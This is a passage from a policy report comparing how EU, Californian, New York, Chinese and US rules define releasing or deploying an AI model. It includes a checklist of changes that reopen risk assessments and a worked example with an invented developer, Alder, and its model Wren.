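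OpenAI's rule has an advantage over a threshold because it requires a review whenever a model moves to a new stage, even if nobody suspects that the model is dangerous. It also covers the internal stage, where the Hugging Face attack began. But a developer can change a released model's risk considerably without moving it to a new stage, for example by letting customers fine-tune it. The best policy would combine a review at every move with thresholds that apply at all times, and would list the other changes that require new tests.

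### Changes that reopen an assessment

Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a developer makes a material change to a model's training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release. The developer needs to retest only the parts the change affects, which keeps the cost down.

New tools can matter as much as new training. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in their biology copy to web browsing and the removal of refusals. A company that connects an old model to the internet may therefore be offering capabilities that the original tests did not cover, even though the weights are the same.

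Once the weights are public, other people make most of the changes to the model, and no one can test every version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that websites such as Hugging Face struggle to find and remove models that break their rules, and that testing thousands of models for resistance to tampering would take a lot of computing power. The original developer can still test the most popular variants and use the results before publishing its next model.

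The checklist below covers the changes most likely to make an earlier assessment out of date.

| Change | Question to ask | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New users | Does the model now reach children, patients, speakers of another language or people nobody has vetted? | Faults that would hurt the new group, and misuse that vetting used to prevent |
| Fine-tuning | Can customers now change how the model behaves? | Refusals after both harmless and harmful fine-tuning, and the screening of training examples |
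| New tools | Can the model now browse, run code, spend money or work for longer without a person? | Dangerous abilities with the tools connected, and unauthorised actions during long tasks |
| Weaker filters | Has the developer relaxed or removed a filter, even for only a few customers? | What those customers can now get from the model, and what a thief could do with one of their accounts |
| Publication of weights | Could someone outside the company now keep a copy for good? | Everything, on a version trained towards its worst case, before the first download |

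## Finding the legal duties a release triggers

A developer's legal duties begin when it does something defined in a law, such as "placing on the market" or "deploying" a model. The main European, Californian and New York rules don't depend on whether the developer calls the model a preview or generally available. To find out which duties apply, a developer has to compare what it is doing with each law's definitions.

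### Placing a model on the EU market

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for systems. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The rules for models cover "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Large language models such as Claude and GPT-5 qualify.

Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, a developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU. Making a model available means supplying it for others to use or distribute as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The definition sets no minimum number of users. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that it also applies to developers outside Europe. A company that gives away a chatbot to attract subscribers meets the definition,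 but a student who posts a small model as a hobby may not.

The EU AI Act's *Recital 97* lists libraries, APIs, direct downloads and physical copies as ways to place a model on the market. A recital is an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give more examples, including cloud services, copies on a customer's own machines, web chatbots and phone apps, according to *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission follows them when it enforces the law.

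Only a model's first release in the EU counts as placing it on the market. If a developer releases a model there through a chatbot in April and an API in June, its duties for the model start in April.

These duties apply even if a developer offers the model only inside its own product. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and offers that system to others. The recital exempts models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and don't affect people's rights. Under this exemption, a bank could probably use its own model to summarise staff meetings, but not to decide who gets a loan.

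The internal exception does not extend to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks that come from the most advanced models and could spread widely. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under the recital, such models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", but the recital also excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. A leading company's unreleased model that already writes code for its staff could fit both descriptions, and the text doesn't specify which applies.

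The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out four main duties for developers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Only the summary has to be public. For models with systemic risk, Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) also lists adversarial testing, work to reduce the risks, incident reports and adequate cybersecurity.

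These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### When a test counts as a release in the EU

Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not "testing in real world conditions." Article 3 defines this as a temporary trial of a system outside a laboratory to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

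A real-world test does not count as placing a system on the market if it meets the conditions in Article 57 or Article 60. Article 57 covers regulatory sandboxes, in which a developer works under an authority's supervision. Article 60 allows tests outside a sandbox, but, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60* shows, only for the "high-risk" systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2026 the EU added a similar route, the EU AI Act's *Article 60a*, for high-risk systems in products with their own safety laws, such as cars and aircraft. This route is available only where a member state allows it.

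A general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so a developer that tests a new model on 1% of its users cannot rely on Article 60. The Act's general exemption for testing probably doesn't apply either, because it ends when the model reaches the market, and giving a model to a commercial chatbot's users looks like supplying it for use. The developer could argue that the exemption applies because an A/B test measures what users prefer rather than whether the system complies with the law, and so is not "real-world testing" in the Act's sense. This argument is weak because the model still appears to be on the market, but the Act doesn't mention A/B tests and so doesn't rule it out.

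The answer matters less if the test version is only an update of a model that Europeans already use, because the developer already has duties for that model, including keeping its documentation up to date.

### The EU's exemptions for open models

Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties in Article 53, which require documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must use a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. It must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

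These conditions are easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's definition, because the developer doesn't have to publish the training code. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 should qualify. Meta's terms for Muse Spark Open probably don't qualify, because large companies need Meta's agreement before they can sell access to the model.

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. A common rule of thumb shows roughly where that limit lies for an open model:

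training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens.

A model that uses 23 billion parameters per token, as Reflection AI's Beam does, would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 72 trillion tokens. Developers also have to count later training, so the model would reach that total somewhat sooner.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model takes on all the original developer's duties only in exceptional cases. A developer that supplies a model to another company remains responsible for it if that company builds it into a product for Europe. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the developer can avoid this by explicitly excluding the EU market.

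Article 2 separately exempts open-source systems, as opposed to models. The exemption does not cover high-risk systems, prohibited uses or systems with special transparency duties, such as chatbots that must tell people they are talking to a machine.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. One amendment bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and the developer has not taken reasonable precautions.

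Which measures against misuse count as reasonable can depend on the form of release. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains in a recital that a provider that controls its system through a website may have to monitor misuse. When someone gets round the safeguards, the provider's response has to be reasonable given its "release and distribution strategy". A developer that has published the weights cannot repair every copy, so it presumably has to do less after release. Before release, it still has to take precautions such as cleaning the training data and teaching the model to refuse. Under the recital, developers should also plan for foreseeable ways round these precautions that need no "significant technical modification". It is unclear whether removing refusals by fine-tuning, which can be cheap, counts as significant.

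### What "deploy" means in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so a model can trigger the EU's strictest duties without triggering any under these two laws. By the rule of thumb above, a model like Beam would need about 720 trillion training tokens to qualify. The duties fall on whoever trained the model, not on a company that only hosts it, and the heavier ones apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

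California and New York law define "deploy" identically. It means letting a third party use, change or copy a frontier model or combine it with other software, except when access is given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". The definitions appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a policy database's copy of the California law, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026).

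One partner company using the model in its own work is enough to meet the definition, which does not require public access, payment or a minimum number of users. An outside laboratory that only tests the model for dangerous abilities does not count.

Neither law specifies whose purpose matters. In an A/B test, the developer wants to evaluate the model, but the users want answers to their questions. A 1% test is therefore deployment if the users' purpose decides, but not if the developer's does. The users' purpose fits the laws better, because they are meant to inform the public about models that people outside the company use. It is still possible that the developer's purpose decides, since the developer makes the model available.

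Neither state's law counts internal use as deployment. An earlier New York bill had a broader definition of "deploy" that covered using a frontier model or making it available to others, according to New York State Senate records. The final laws deal with internal use separately, as the comparison below shows. It draws on AGORA's text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and, for the fines, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

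| Duty | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Public, before or at deployment | The same |
| Safety framework, for large developers | Public, with a review every year | The same |
| Risks of internal use, for large developers | Confidential summary to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | The same, but the state must agree to a different schedule |
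| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours |
| Registration, for large developers | None | A disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The transparency report covers the model's languages, intended uses, restrictions and release date, among other things. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A model card that contains this information meets the requirement.

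Neither law defines "release date". A developer that gave access to partners in March and to the public in April could report April as the release date, even if deployment legally began in March.

A developer also has to publish a report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. Large developers describe in their own safety frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial, so they can influence how often they have to report. If a company's framework mentioned only new training runs, for example, the company might not have to report when it connects an old model to new tools.

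California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York amended its act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But New York's AI office may add reporting duties by regulation, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office has opened registration and that the attorney general has set up an enforcement team.

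CalMatters' *SB 53* page describes another Californian law, which requires documentation about training data to be published before a generative AI system becomes publicly available to Californians. A partner preview would therefore trigger SB 53 but probably not this duty.

### Serving the public in China

China's main rules on chatbots, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, took effect in August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China. Companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering such a service are exempt.

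A provider is responsible for the content its service produces. It must stop illegal output, protect users' data and handle complaints. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, it must also undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. A company counts as a provider under these rules even if it offers the service through an API.

The measures do not define "the public" or mention user tests. A trial on 1% of a public chatbot's users is probably covered, since those users are members of the public. A model that only the staff of a few companies use is probably exempt, unless one of those companies builds it into a public app.

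A release may also be subject to export controls, which can vary with its form. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. Under the draft, a developer would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or an API. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process.

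Under these rules, a Chinese company could serve customers in Brazil from a data centre in Shanghai without a licence, but it would apparently need one to put a copy of the model in São Paulo to make the service faster. Publishing a restricted model's weights for the first time would require a licence under the simpler process, although people abroad could use them freely afterwards. The final rules may differ. Until they take effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

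### How US export rules treat weights and access

The main US export rules for civilian technology, the Export Administration Regulations, do not cover technology or software that is "published", meaning that the public can get it, for example from an open website, without restrictions on passing it on. Weights that anyone can download and share fit this description, but gated weights do not. A licence that forbids people to share their copies might also disqualify weights.

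In January 2025 the Commerce Department introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most capable closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Open-weight models were exempt. That May, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Exporters of closed weights still face the general restrictions on embargoed countries, blacklisted organisations and uses such as weapons of mass destruction.

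These export rules apply less readily to hosted access because the weights stay on the developer's machines. Since 2009, Commerce Department guidance has treated remote computing as a service rather than an export of the software or hardware behind it. The rules also cover foreign nationals inside the United States, but normally when they receive controlled technology or source code, and chatbot users usually receive neither.

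The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used export powers to bar foreign nationals from hosted models. To prepare for another such order, a developer needs a way to check its customers' nationality.

Both the US rules and the Chinese draft are more lenient towards published weights than towards closed ones, even though publication gives foreigners the most access. The practical reason is that a government can't control the export of a file that is already on the internet. But the exemption means that publishing a model can be legally easier than sending it to one trusted partner abroad.

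### Five releases under four sets of rules

Suppose Alder, the invented company that developed the model Wren, is choosing how to first release it. Wren took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, Alder has more than $500 million in revenue, and each form of release would reach people in all four places. The Chinese column covers the rules on public services, not the draft export controls.

| First release | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | China's public service rules |
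|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on 1% of chatbot users | Probably on the market | **Open:** depends on whose purpose counts | **Open** for the report, but Alder must register | Probably apply |
| Preview for 20 partner firms | On the market if partners use it in their work; **open** if they only test it | Deployed, unless partners mainly evaluate it | As in California, but Alder must register | Probably don't apply, unless a partner serves the public with it |
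| Chatbot only | On the market | Deployed | Deployed | Apply |
| Paid API | On the market | Deployed | Deployed | Apply to public services; **open** if all customers are businesses |
| Free weights download | On the market, with no open-source exemption | Deployed | Deployed | **Open:** a file may not be a service, but hosting the model for the public is |

New York's registration duty covers developing, deploying and operating a model, so if Alder does any of these in the state, it has to register before the first outsider uses Wren.

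Wren does not qualify for the EU's open-source exemption because its training took more than ten times the number of operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk. A much smaller model under a permissive licence would qualify. It would also fall outside both American state laws, so its developer would only have to adopt a copyright policy, publish a training summary and meet a few general duties.

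The partner preview is difficult to classify in the EU because supplying a model for "use" might include supplying it for a test. If a laboratory tests Wren for Alder and then deletes its results, Alder can reasonably call this testing before market entry. That is harder to argue if a partner tests Wren on the partner's own software and keeps the repairs.

### What a developer gains by choosing a label

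SB 53 has no exception for releases called "experimental" or "preview." If the law had been in force when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the model had been above the threshold, Google's report would have been due when the free experimental version became available, about three weeks before Google published one.

The word "evaluation" is more useful to a developer. If Alder's 20 partners get Wren in March mainly to evaluate it, the transparency report can wait until the public launch in April. The actual purpose of the release should decide whether the report can wait, and regulators can check that purpose by asking what the partners agreed to do, whether they pay, and whether they send back test results. Anthropic's Glasswing partners paid for Mythos Preview and used it to find flaws in their own software, which looks like use rather than evaluation.

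A company can also gain by calling a new version a minor update, since it then needs no new report in California or New York. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle, and a company that expects a subtle change might honestly decide that it is not substantial.

In the EU, a developer that releases a model as open source can be exempt from two of the four main duties, but only if the licence and the published materials meet the conditions. A developer that keeps a model internal avoids the public reports in both states. Large developers still have to send the authorities the confidential summaries, which contain some information about the risks that the public doesn't get.

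Fines do little to discourage such choices. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for counting as large, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The likely damage to a company's reputation may matter more, but only if outsiders can find out when access actually began.

A developer that isn't sure whether a test or preview counts as deployment can publish its transparency report when the first outsiders get access. This takes little extra work if the safety tests are finished, because a model card can serve as the report. The developer can add the results of the trial later.
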